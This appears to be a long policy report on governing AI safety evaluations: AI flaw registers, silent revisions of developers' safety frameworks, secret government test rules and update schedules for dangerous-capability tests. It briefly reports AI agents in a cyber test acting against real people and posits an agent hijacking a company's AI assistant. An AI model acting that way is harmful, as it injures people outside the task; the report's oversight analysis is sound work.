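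The hardest problem is publication. The CVE Program requires its authorities to reject an identifier if nobody makes the flaw public, because users need to know what to repair. But a published test item can end up in training data, and some items are dangerous in themselves. The register could publish a general description of the failure and keep the prompts secret. Developers could still train against the description, so evaluators would also need unfamiliar scenarios.

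The CVE list's rules allow authorities to recognize a new flaw when technology or attitudes change, such as when people stop accepting software that sends data without encryption. An AI register could adopt the same rule and add a harm that people used to tolerate, without rewriting its older records.

### Existing proposals

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open-source project that began in 2022, partly solves the boundary problem. It distinguishes a report, which documents one example of a failure, from a vulnerability, which describes the general type of failure. Many wordings of a jailbreak could therefore be separate reports under one vulnerability. Someone still has to decide which reports belong together, and that takes more judgment than checking whether two programs share code. AVID also covers ethical and performance problems, which the CVE list mostly leaves out.

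*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a process for reporting AI flaws, including those that break no security rule. Developers would state what their model is meant to do, and an independent panel would settle disputes over whether a reported behavior is a flaw. The scope could expand as people discover new problems. However, a panel that hears every dispute would become slow if reports multiplied as they have for software.

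In the same year, US senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced a bill that would have had NIST and CISA adapt the existing vulnerability systems to AI. Congress didn't pass it. Using the NVD would have avoided the need for a new institution, but sent AI reports to analysts who already had a backlog.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) calls for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and developer programs that accept reports of more than security bugs. It also proposes shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected, because a flaw in one company's model often appears in others. A researcher could then report a jailbreak once instead of contacting every developer. A standard form would make reports easier to sort but also easier to generate with AI, so whoever runs the system would need enough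 staff or reliable software to reproduce the failures before passing them on.

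## Who may change a safety standard, and can outsiders see the change?

The CVE Program's board has to announce changes to its rules in advance and can't apply them to old records. An AI developer has far more freedom with its safety framework, because the same company writes the rules, runs most of the evaluations and decides what the results mean. It can revise the framework to cover a new risk, or to escape a restriction that its next model would trigger.

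### Adaptation or weakening?

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model scores 50% on a cyber test, and the company's newest model scores 52%. The company raises the threshold to 60% and explains that models scoring below 60% have proved unable to carry out real attacks. That may be true, but a company that only wanted to release its model on time could publish the same threshold and explanation.

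Real revisions can be just as ambiguous. Anthropic's narrower definition of a dangerous model in biology and chemistry fixed a problem with the old wording but also made the company's next model less likely to cross the threshold.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. During the study, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards, and its new text said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. The researchers point out that a company can simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice, or do the reverse. They argue that without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders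 can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework or weakened it.

The company normally decides whether to revise its own framework. At Anthropic, the board of directors approves changes and consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The governance section of Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils, but the 2025 revision refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Some frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards without revising the text. OpenAI's allows this if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection.

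### How much of the change do developers announce?

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much a reader could learn about these changes from the developers themselves. Zhu collected every public version available of the frameworks that twelve developers published around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, along with each company's own account of its changes. Seven of the twelve had published more than one version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of their revisions, counting as a commitment any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, however weakly.

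Zhu called a change material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength is not. Zhu then sorted the material changes by what a reader of the company's account alone would learn:

- A change is announced if the reader would learn that this commitment changed and in which direction.
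- It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change.
- It is silent if the account doesn't identify even the group.

If A, P and S are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, the two versions of Zhu's "silent revision rate" are

strict rate = (S + P) / (A + P + S)

lenient rate = S / (A + P + S).

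Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The rate of unannounced changes is therefore 64% (252/392) on the strict measure, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, and 30% (118/392) on the lenient measure, which does not.

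| Revision | Material changes | Words in the account | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 4,710 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 14,274 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 1,971 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 863 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 358 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 1,353 | 67% | 42% |
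| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 291 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 2,139 | 71% | 25% |

A long account can still leave out many changes. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, mostly to explain its reasons, but did not announce or only partially announced two-thirds of the changes. Google DeepMind did better with a 358-word bulleted list. Companies that listed more items tended to have lower strict rates, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

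xAI made the other four revisions without publishing any account of them, and Zhu left them out of the rates. Counting their 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. But the rates also leave out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Zhu traced one of these, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries of the same revision omitted two of the five or announced them only partially.

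Most changes to existing commitments made them weaker. Of 306 changes across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. This figure leaves out 173 commitments that the companies added. Counting them all as strengthenings would lower the share to 48%, although a new commitment on one subject doesn't make up for a lost one on another. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% figure falls to 70%.

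Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict definition, 70% of weakenings were unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. Under the lenient definition, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Only the strict definition counts partial announcements as unannounced, and these made up 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. Companies often named the subject of a weakening without making clear that they had weakened anything.

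One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had applied to AI that sped up AI development substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The revised threshold compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number, but the company described its threshold definitions as "sharpened" when it announced the change. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access, leaving only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and did not mention this in its twelve-item changelog. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer includes a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, which matters for risks that nobody has defined yet. Meta was more open about a major weakening, stating in its changelog that the measure for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

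Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as spelling corrections. But Meta deleted the words "match or" from its framework's statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only match the capabilities of existing frontier models. A citation of "version 1.1" could therefore refer to either text. Zhu's collection stores a checksum for each file, so later readers can tell the two apart.

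### How reliable are Zhu's figures?

A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments, and Zhu then checked 244 individually and spot-checked the rest. After three more runs by the same model, Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments on which any run had disagreed. No other person coded the texts independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, although its figures are not unusually favorable.

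As a further check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker. They agreed less on whether the company had announced the change, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were about whether a change had been announced or partially announced.

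The lenient rate depends heavily on such judgments. It fell from 53% to 30% during the re-examination, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates are lower if all the changes in one section of a framework count as a single change, at 49% for the strict rate and 20% for the lenient rate. The finding that companies leave a large share of changes unclear is therefore more reliable than any of the exact percentages.

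Zhu had no comparison group, so the data can't show whether companies in other industries announce more of their changes. The rates also don't show why companies leave changes out. The people who write a changelog may describe the main themes of a revision as they understood it and overlook changes to individual commitments. Zhu notes that this would explain why accounts are incomplete but not why weakenings are harder to find.

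In this study, a "weakening" is a change in what the text requires a company to do, and such a change isn't necessarily a bad idea. A company whose framework was vague from the start has few commitments to loosen. Anthropic accounts for 103 of the 230 weakenings partly because it had made many specific commitments.

### Rules on how often to evaluate

Several developers have changed their commitments on how often they evaluate their models. In 2025, few had a clear rule. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, 10% or less for evaluation frequency.

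| Developer | Rule in the version scored | Score | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods | 100% | Version 3.0 (February 2026) has risk reports every three to six months |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | 90% | Version 2.0 (July 2026) has an assessment before launch and evaluations after it |
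| Microsoft | At least every six months | 75% | Since February 2026, it reviews the framework itself at least every 12 months instead of every six |
| G42 | Internal reports on results at least every six months | 50% | No new version |
| Magic | A score of 50% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench as a trigger | 50% | No new version |

Effective compute measures the computing power used in training, including gains in efficiency. A rule based on it keeps pace with progress because a company that scales up faster has to evaluate sooner. But it doesn't count what a model gains later from better tools or fine-tuning, so Anthropic paired it with a six-month limit. Outsiders also can't easily check it, since they rarely know how much computing power a company has used.

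A calendar rule is easy to check, because anyone can see whether a report appeared on time. But when AI progress speeds up, capabilities change more within a fixed period. At AISI's February 2026 rate, the time horizon for cyber tasks grows about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six.

Magic, a small coding company, tied its rule to a capability. That makes sense as long as the benchmark still reflects real ability, but leaked or faulty items in a public benchmark weaken any rule that names it. Naver, a South Korean internet company, now ties evaluation to a product's launch. A rule based only on launches doesn't cover a model that staff use internally for months before launch, and such use can be risky, as OpenAI recognized when it paused some internal work with Astra.

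Zhu classified Anthropic's change as a weakening because the company dropped the compute trigger. Anthropic's announcement described the new reporting schedule but didn't mention removing the trigger. It is debatable whether the new rule is weaker in practice. Under the old rule, Anthropic could release several slightly better models in a row without a full assessment for up to six months, and the new rule requires a report at least that often. But if a much larger model arrives just after a report, the schedule alone doesn't require another for up to six months.

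### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of two sets of rules that now govern how developers report revisions. It requires large developers to publish a framework. If they make a "material modification", a term the law doesn't define, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Since the fine depends on the company's own text, a company that expects to break a commitment has a reason to remove it first.

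Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months. Each update must include a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, and the developer must send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. As Zhu describes them, both sets of rules let the developer decide whether to change its framework and regulate only how it reports the change. By contrast, companies can't rewrite the EU's harmonised standards themselves.

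Zhu argues that a developer can comply with either set of rules and still leave readers unsure what it changed. One example is Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which closely follows SB 53's wording but adds a changelog, which the California law doesn't require. In the June 2026 entry, Anthropic writes that it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but doesn't say whether it raised or lowered the threshold. Readers couldn't compare the texts either, because the three earlier versions were no longer on Anthropic's portal when Zhu collected the documents.

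Zhu therefore proposes that developers also be required to list every material change to a commitment, and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would satisfy this duty automatically. There is no sign that requiring a justification has made revisions clearer. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect.

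Microsoft lengthened the interval between reviews of its framework from six months to twelve, which it described as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The EU's Code requires a review at least every twelve months, so a rule meant to ensure regular reviews may have led Microsoft to review its framework half as often.

A developer already knows what it changed in its framework, so it can list the changes with far less work than outsiders need to find them. The simplest of several serious objections to requiring such a list is that the frameworks are public, so anyone with two versions can compare them, and software can mark the differences in seconds. Zhu's study shows that outsiders can do this work, but it took a great deal of labor and depends on someone having kept the old text. Zhu had to take 14 files from the Internet Archive and couldn't retrieve three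 versions at all.

Another objection is that a complete list can hide the important changes. The redline from Anthropic's version 3.0 to 3.1 contains 15 edits. Six are purely editorial, and no published text states the direction of two of the five material changes. A major revision would produce hundreds of edits. Asking developers to pick out the important ones would help, but they would then be judging their own changes and could call a doubtful change an improvement. Zhu's 54 mixed cases show how debatable such judgments can be. The AI Office receives every update, so it could check a sample of them.

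The most serious objection is that companies may avoid making specific commitments if every loosened one appears on a public list. A company could probably stay off the list by promising to test "as appropriate" instead of every three months. Early commitments are also guesses, and companies need room to correct them. The Frontier Model Forum argued in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. A public list would still let companies correct their commitments, but it would do less to keep them from making vague ones. For that, a regulator would have to require certain commitments to be specific, such as how often a developer evaluates its models.

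Zhu wants a justification as well as a list, because a list alone would not settle whether a change was justified. With both, a critic could at least ask a company to defend a particular change.

### Secret tests and secret rules

Keeping test items secret, as NIST does, helps prevent contamination and can stop dangerous details from spreading. These reasons don't apply in the same way to the rules for using a test. For example, a rule might require extra safeguards for a model that completes a certain cyber range in half of its attempts. Publishing that rule reveals none of the answers, so a model can't pass by memorizing the rule. Publishing it also lets outsiders check whether an evaluator treated two companies alike and whether the rule changed from one model to the next.

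An evaluator might still keep a threshold secret so that developers can't train a model to score just below it and foreign governments can't learn which capabilities worry the evaluator most. The first reason is weak if the developers being tested already know the threshold, because secrecy then hides it only from everyone else.

The US government has kept both its tests and its rules secret. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the order gave federal agencies until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and determining the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) mentions reports that the government had told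 CAISI, NIST's center for AI evaluation, to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced models. If the reports are true, the public would also lose access to some results.

The White House announced in early August that it had finished its AI testing framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers' participation is voluntary and that the tests assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The White House didn't release the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It also wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). But Data Privacy + Security Insider writes that the government had sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and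 Google, which jointly submitted edits. Companies covered by the framework could therefore influence its rules, while the public and smaller competitors couldn't read them.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August and sued for it on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the government is in effect choosing which companies can release their models, without oversight from Congress or the public. Semafor reports that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. The consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

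*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government handed over 132 pages of records in mid-September, but that they revealed very little. The two sides then agreed on what the government would look for next. On 30 October the government refused to produce the key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

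Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the 30 records it withheld, which total 60 pages. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government argues that releasing classified material could gravely damage national security, and that it can't separate out any part of the records for release. It also cites the confidentiality of advice within the government and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

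Another 28 of the records on the list are messages to AI companies about which "trusted partners" could use a covered model before its release. The earliest dates from 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework, so the government was already making decisions of this kind while it was still writing the rules. Outsiders can't tell whether the final version changed how it made those decisions.

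The government could reduce this problem without releasing any test items. It could publish the decision rule with a version number and date, announce each change, and release a checksum of the hidden test files. A court or an inspector with a security clearance could then confirm that two companies faced the same test under the same rule. If the threshold is too sensitive to publish, the government could at least disclose when it changes and whether it becomes stricter.

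## How often should each part of a safety evaluation standard change?

Benchmark makers, standards bodies and AI developers have tried or proposed five kinds of schedule. A standard's method and the wording of its thresholds can stay valid for years, so a fixed calendar suits them. The test needs a mix of schedules: a core that stays the same until it nears saturation, new tasks every few months, and a quick way to add tasks in an emergency.

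### Five kinds of schedule

With a fixed calendar, the maintainer sets the dates of reviews or new editions in advance. The EU taskforce that Paskov and colleagues proposed would have published updated standards about once a year. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if, for example, the model hasn't changed or they will release a more capable one within a month. A calendar lets companies plan, and outsiders can see when a report is late. But it also lets developers time a release to avoid a harder test, for instance by releasing a model in May if the test is due in June.

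A trigger is a stated event that leads the maintainer to change the standard. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report evaluations, recommends naming who maintains the test and choosing triggers in advance, such as saturation, contamination or a change in the model. The EU's Code uses triggers as well as scheduled updates. A developer must update its report early if it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One possible ground is a major improvement in evaluation methods, so a new test could oblige developers to reassess models already on the market.

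AISI made a change of this kind in 2026, after AI agents in a cyber test took action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reassessed how it designs its tests. By 1 October, one to two months after the report, it was able to resume most evaluation work. The new controls may make results harder to compare with earlier ones, because an agent with less internet access could score lower without being less capable.

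With continuous renewal, the maintainer keeps replacing items, as *AIR-BENCH Live* does when governments publish new rules. This covers new risks quickly and gives developers little time to train for particular items, but the test keeps changing, so some versions need to be frozen for comparing results over time. *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for checking facts in AI-written research reports, requires every result to name the benchmark's version. It also requires comparisons over time to use a frozen copy of the benchmark or rescore stored answers under one version. People recheck the benchmark once AI agents have changed more than about 5% of its verdicts.

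A standard can have a fixed core of test items that measures the trend and a fast-changing supplement that covers new risks. Humanity's Last Exam now has a similar arrangement, with a fixed set of questions and a rolling one. NAEP also kept a long-term series of school tests beside its main assessment. The maintainer has to pay for both parts, but changing the supplement doesn't affect the core score.

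An emergency addition introduces a few tasks within days or weeks. NIST's 2023 patch release, which had a two-week comment period, shows that a standards body can move almost this fast. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar process for withdrawing tests, in which the EU's AI Office would normally announce withdrawals after scheduled reviews but would send an immediate notice if someone found a critical weakness. Emergency tasks get less checking than others, so they are more likely to contain mistakes.

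| Schedule | Comparability | Delay in covering a new risk | Cost | Resistance to gaming | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | High within each edition | Long | Low and predictable | Low | High |
| Change on a trigger | High until the change | Medium | Irregular | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous renewal | Low without frozen versions | Short | High | High | Low |
| Pinned core with supplement | High for the core | Short for the supplement | Fairly high | Medium | High for the core |
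| Emergency addition | High if scored separately | Very short | High per task | High at first | Low until someone confirms it |

These ratings are rough, and any schedule would do worse than its rating if run badly. Continuous renewal, for example, can go only as fast as people check the new items.

### How long a new risk goes untested

Suppose a maintainer fixes the contents of a new edition every T months and then needs a lead time of L months to write, check and release it. A risk that appears at a random moment first waits for the next date on which the contents are fixed. That takes between 0 and T months, or T/2 on average. It then waits another L months until the new edition is in use:

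average delay = T/2 + L

longest delay = T + L.

| Interval (T) | Lead time (L) | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 7.5 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 2 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |

For a standard updated yearly with six months' lead time, halving either the interval between editions or the lead time cuts the average delay by three months. Halving the interval cuts the longest delay by six months, compared with three for halving the lead time. But publishing more often cannot bring the delay below the lead time. A maintainer who already publishes quarterly and needs six months to prepare each edition would gain little from publishing monthly, and would have six editions in preparation at once.

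AI companies release models too often for a yearly cycle to keep up. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect release dates and testing periods from system cards and other reports, then spot-checked the results. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The gaps were 56 and 73 days, or about two months on average. If a new risk had first appeared in one of these models and Anthropic had kept up that pace, it would have released five more models on average, and eight at worst, before a yearly cycle with six months' lead time covered the risk. With a quarterly cycle and two months' lead time, it would have released one more on average. Two gaps at one company are a small sample, but other developers were releasing models too.

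The formula assumes that someone notices the risk immediately. If noticing it takes two months, every delay in the table is two months longer. Incident reports can help people notice risks sooner. Under the EU's Code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. But incident reports only reveal risks that have already caused an incident, and the developer first has to find out that its model played a part.

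Many new risks arrive with new models, so a maintainer could finalize an edition's contents shortly after a major release instead of shortly before one. Because several companies release models every few months, no date will suit every release.

Changing a standard in response to a trigger event removes the wait for the next scheduled date, but not the time needed to build a new test. If building the test takes six months, a trigger lowers the average delay from 12 months to six months plus the time it takes to notice the event. An emergency addition is faster because writing five tasks takes much less time than building a whole test.

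### When should work on a replacement start?

Maintainers can see saturation coming more easily than a new risk, so they can start work before they need the new test. The formula for a test's useful life assumes that the log-odds of the best model's success rise by a constant amount r each month. Suppose that evaluators want the replacement in use when the best model reaches 90%, where the log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.2. If the replacement takes L months, work has to start when the log-odds are ln 9 − rL. Converted back into a score, this is

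starting score = 9 / (9 + e^(rL)).

If r is 0.3 and the replacement takes six months to build, the log-odds will rise by 1.8 in that time. Work must therefore begin when the log-odds are 0.4, which is a score of about 60%. If the maintainer waits until the best model scores 90%, the model will score about 98% by the time the new test is ready.

| Monthly rise in log-odds | 3 months to replace | 6 months to replace | 12 months to replace |
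|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 83% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 73% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 60% | 20% |

If progress is rapid and a new test takes a year to prepare, the maintainer has to start on the next test when the best model scores only 20% on the current one. On many new tests, the best model already scores above 20% at release, so work on the successor would have to begin before then.

*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images, video and text, includes a playbook for maintaining such tests. It recommends matching the update interval to how quickly the subject changes, for example weekly for questions about current events, quarterly or half-yearly for general reasoning, and yearly for agents in simulated environments. Before each release, the maintainer would freeze the items to validate them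 and check for leaks. The playbook also includes a common rule of thumb, which is to retire a test at 90%. Once models score above that with little variation, the maintainer would turn the test into development or training material and promote a harder one.

Maintainers can start work on a new test at 60% and still follow the 90% rule, which only sets when to stop using the old test. A maintainer who waits until 90% to begin the new test will have no good test for the next six months. Releasing a retired test as training material makes less sense for safety tests, because evaluators may need some of its tasks as anchor items, and tasks about cyberattacks or biological weapons could help someone cause harm.

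Scores on a test with many faulty items, such as SWE-bench Verified, may never reach 90%. The maintainer therefore also needs a rule for when scores stop rising, such as auditing the unsolved tasks if the best score has barely changed in six months.

Many dangerous-capability tests need replacing well before models score 90% on them, because their main purpose is to rule out a dangerous ability, which may require a much lower score. If experts can rule out the ability only while a model scores below 50%, then with the same rate of progress and lead time, work on a harder test must start when the best model scores about 14%.

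The calculation is also only as accurate as the forecast of progress. If r rises to 0.4 just after work starts at 60%, the best model will reach 90% in four and a half months, six weeks before the replacement is ready. A single new model saturated Zero Energy, so no starting score would have helped. For tests with one long task, the safest course is to start building the next test as soon as the last is finished.

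### A cyber standard over 24 months

An example with invented numbers shows how the schedules fit together. Suppose a government institute maintains a cyber standard with a core of 100 secret tasks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open collection of cyber ranges, offers examples of what to include. In its tests, AI systems exploited flaws in websites, moved through company-like networks, found flaws that were not part of the benchmark, and altered their attack code to get past a computer's defences. Results varied a lot between runs, so the institute gives a model ten attempts at each task.

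| Part of the standard | When it changes |
|---|---|
| Method for running tests and reporting results | Review every 12 months |
| Core tasks, harness, token limit and grader | Pinned until a new core replaces the old one |
| Supplement of 20 tasks | New tasks every 3 months |
| Emergency tasks | Within 2 weeks of a serious event |
| Wording of the threshold | Review every 12 months |
| Score that counts as crossing the threshold | Reset with every new core |

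At the start, the best model scores 30% on the core, and its log-odds of success rise by 0.2 a month. The institute needs six months to build a new core, and it wants to run both cores for three months before the best model scores 90% on the old one, because linking works poorly near the top of a test. It therefore has to start nine months before the model reaches 90%. The log-odds rise by 1.8 in that time, so work has to begin when the model scores about 60%, the same score as in the earlier calculation.

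| Month | Event | Best score on core 1 | Best score on core 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Core 1 comes into use | 30% | |
| 4 | The best model reaches the threshold | about 50% | |
| 6 | Work starts on core 2 | 59% | |
| 7 | The institute adds emergency tasks | 63% | |
| 12 | Core 2 comes into use beside core 1 | 83% | 30% |
| 15 | The institute stops using core 1 for the strongest models | 90% | 44% |
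| 18 | Work starts on core 3 | | 59% |
| 24 | Core 3 comes into use beside core 2 | | 83% |

The core changes once a year here only because of the assumed rate of progress. If the log-odds rose by 0.3 a month, work on core 2 would have to start at 38%, about a month after core 1 came out. The institute would then need a new core roughly every seven months and would almost always be building one.

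The institute fixes the contents of each supplement two months before releasing it. It scores the supplement separately, and every developer has to run it. Tasks that work well become candidates for the next core. Core 2 also includes 25 tasks from core 1 as anchor items, which don't count towards its main score.

The institute publishes its triggers in advance, together with what each one leads to:

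- If attackers use an AI ability that no task covers, it writes emergency tasks.
- If a model does something dangerous during a test that the scoring doesn't record, it also writes emergency tasks.
- If one new model raises the best core score by more than 20 points, it immediately starts on the next core.
- If an audit finds faults in more than 5% of the core tasks, it repairs them and rescores or reruns the affected models.

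In month 7, just after the institute has finalized the supplement for month 9, attackers use an AI agent to take control of a company's own AI assistant. No task covers this kind of attack, and the next supplement that can add one won't come out until month 12, almost five months later. The institute writes five emergency tasks in two weeks and marks them as provisional. They expire after three months unless a board of experts confirms them. The board confirms them, and they join the supplement in month 12.

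The threshold takes more care. It requires extra safeguards for a model that can take over a weakly defended company network without help. Experts decided that a score of 50% on core 1 shows this ability, and the best model reached that score soon after month 4. In month 12, the same model scores 83% on core 1 and 30% on core 2, a difference of 2.4 in log-odds. Under the Rasch model, 50% on core 1 corresponds to only about 8% on core 2. At that score, a handful of tasks would decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, so core 2 is a poor test of this ability.

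The institute therefore has experts interpret the core 2 results instead of converting the number. While both cores are in use, a model needs the safeguards if it scores at least 50% on core 1 or if the experts conclude from core 2 that it has the ability. From month 15, the institute assumes that the strongest new models are above this threshold unless the developer can show otherwise. It keeps core 1 for weaker models, such as small ones that people can run on their own computers, because a test that is too easy for the best model can still be hard enough for others.

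Core 2 is more useful for a higher threshold, such as the ability to attack a well-defended network. Once experts have set a score for that threshold, the institute publishes the threshold's wording, the new score and its reasons together, so that developers can tell whether the threshold has become stricter or the test has become harder.

### Do evaluators have time to run two versions?

Running two cores for three months seems unreasonable when evaluators have only a few days with a model. The EU's Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the testing times miclchen collected are shorter.

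| Model | Released | Evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline, since METR had more time with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5. They also leave out evaluations whose length nobody published. But the time AISI had with Anthropic's Opus models fell by more than half between November and February. Some testers say in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, that they now get days instead of weeks. Several groups often share one connection to the model with a usage limit, so they may not be able to make full use of even those days.

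Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. They can still use existing tools to find obvious problems, but their conclusions are less certain. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take significant time to develop.

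Short testing periods are a good reason to prepare the supplement on a schedule. An evaluator with 20 finished tasks can start testing a new model on the first day, rather than running out of time because the tasks still have to be written.

The tests are also getting longer. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI has released a free tool that stops running a task once the estimate of the model's success rate is precise or stable enough, and uses the remaining computation on tasks where the estimate is still uncertain. For example, if a task is set to run ten times and the model fails the first several attempts, the rest might not be needed. This could save enough computation to run a second version, but evaluators would have to keep the stopping rule fixed along with the rest of the harness.

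The developer needs results from the newest test and the supplement before a model's release, because they affect whether and how it releases the model. Evaluators can run the old core in the weeks after release, since it only helps to link scores. They also don't need to run it on every model, because a few models that score in the middle of both tests are more useful for linking than many that score near the top.

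Testing after release also has problems. Charnock and colleagues note that a public model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and that usage limits can prevent evaluators from collecting enough results. The public version may also differ from the one evaluators tested before release. Developers would therefore have to keep the tested version available to evaluators, without its usual safeguards, for at least as long as the two cores overlap.

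Another solution is to require more time for testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. A developer would file a checksum of the model with an auditor and could use the model only for safety testing until the period ended, even inside the company. Ten calendar days is much less than the 20 business days in the EU's Code. Ninety days is longer than either gap between the three Claude releases, so a company keeping that pace would always have at least one model waiting. The company could continue training during the wait, which makes the delay less disruptive but means that the next model may be nearly ready when testing ends.

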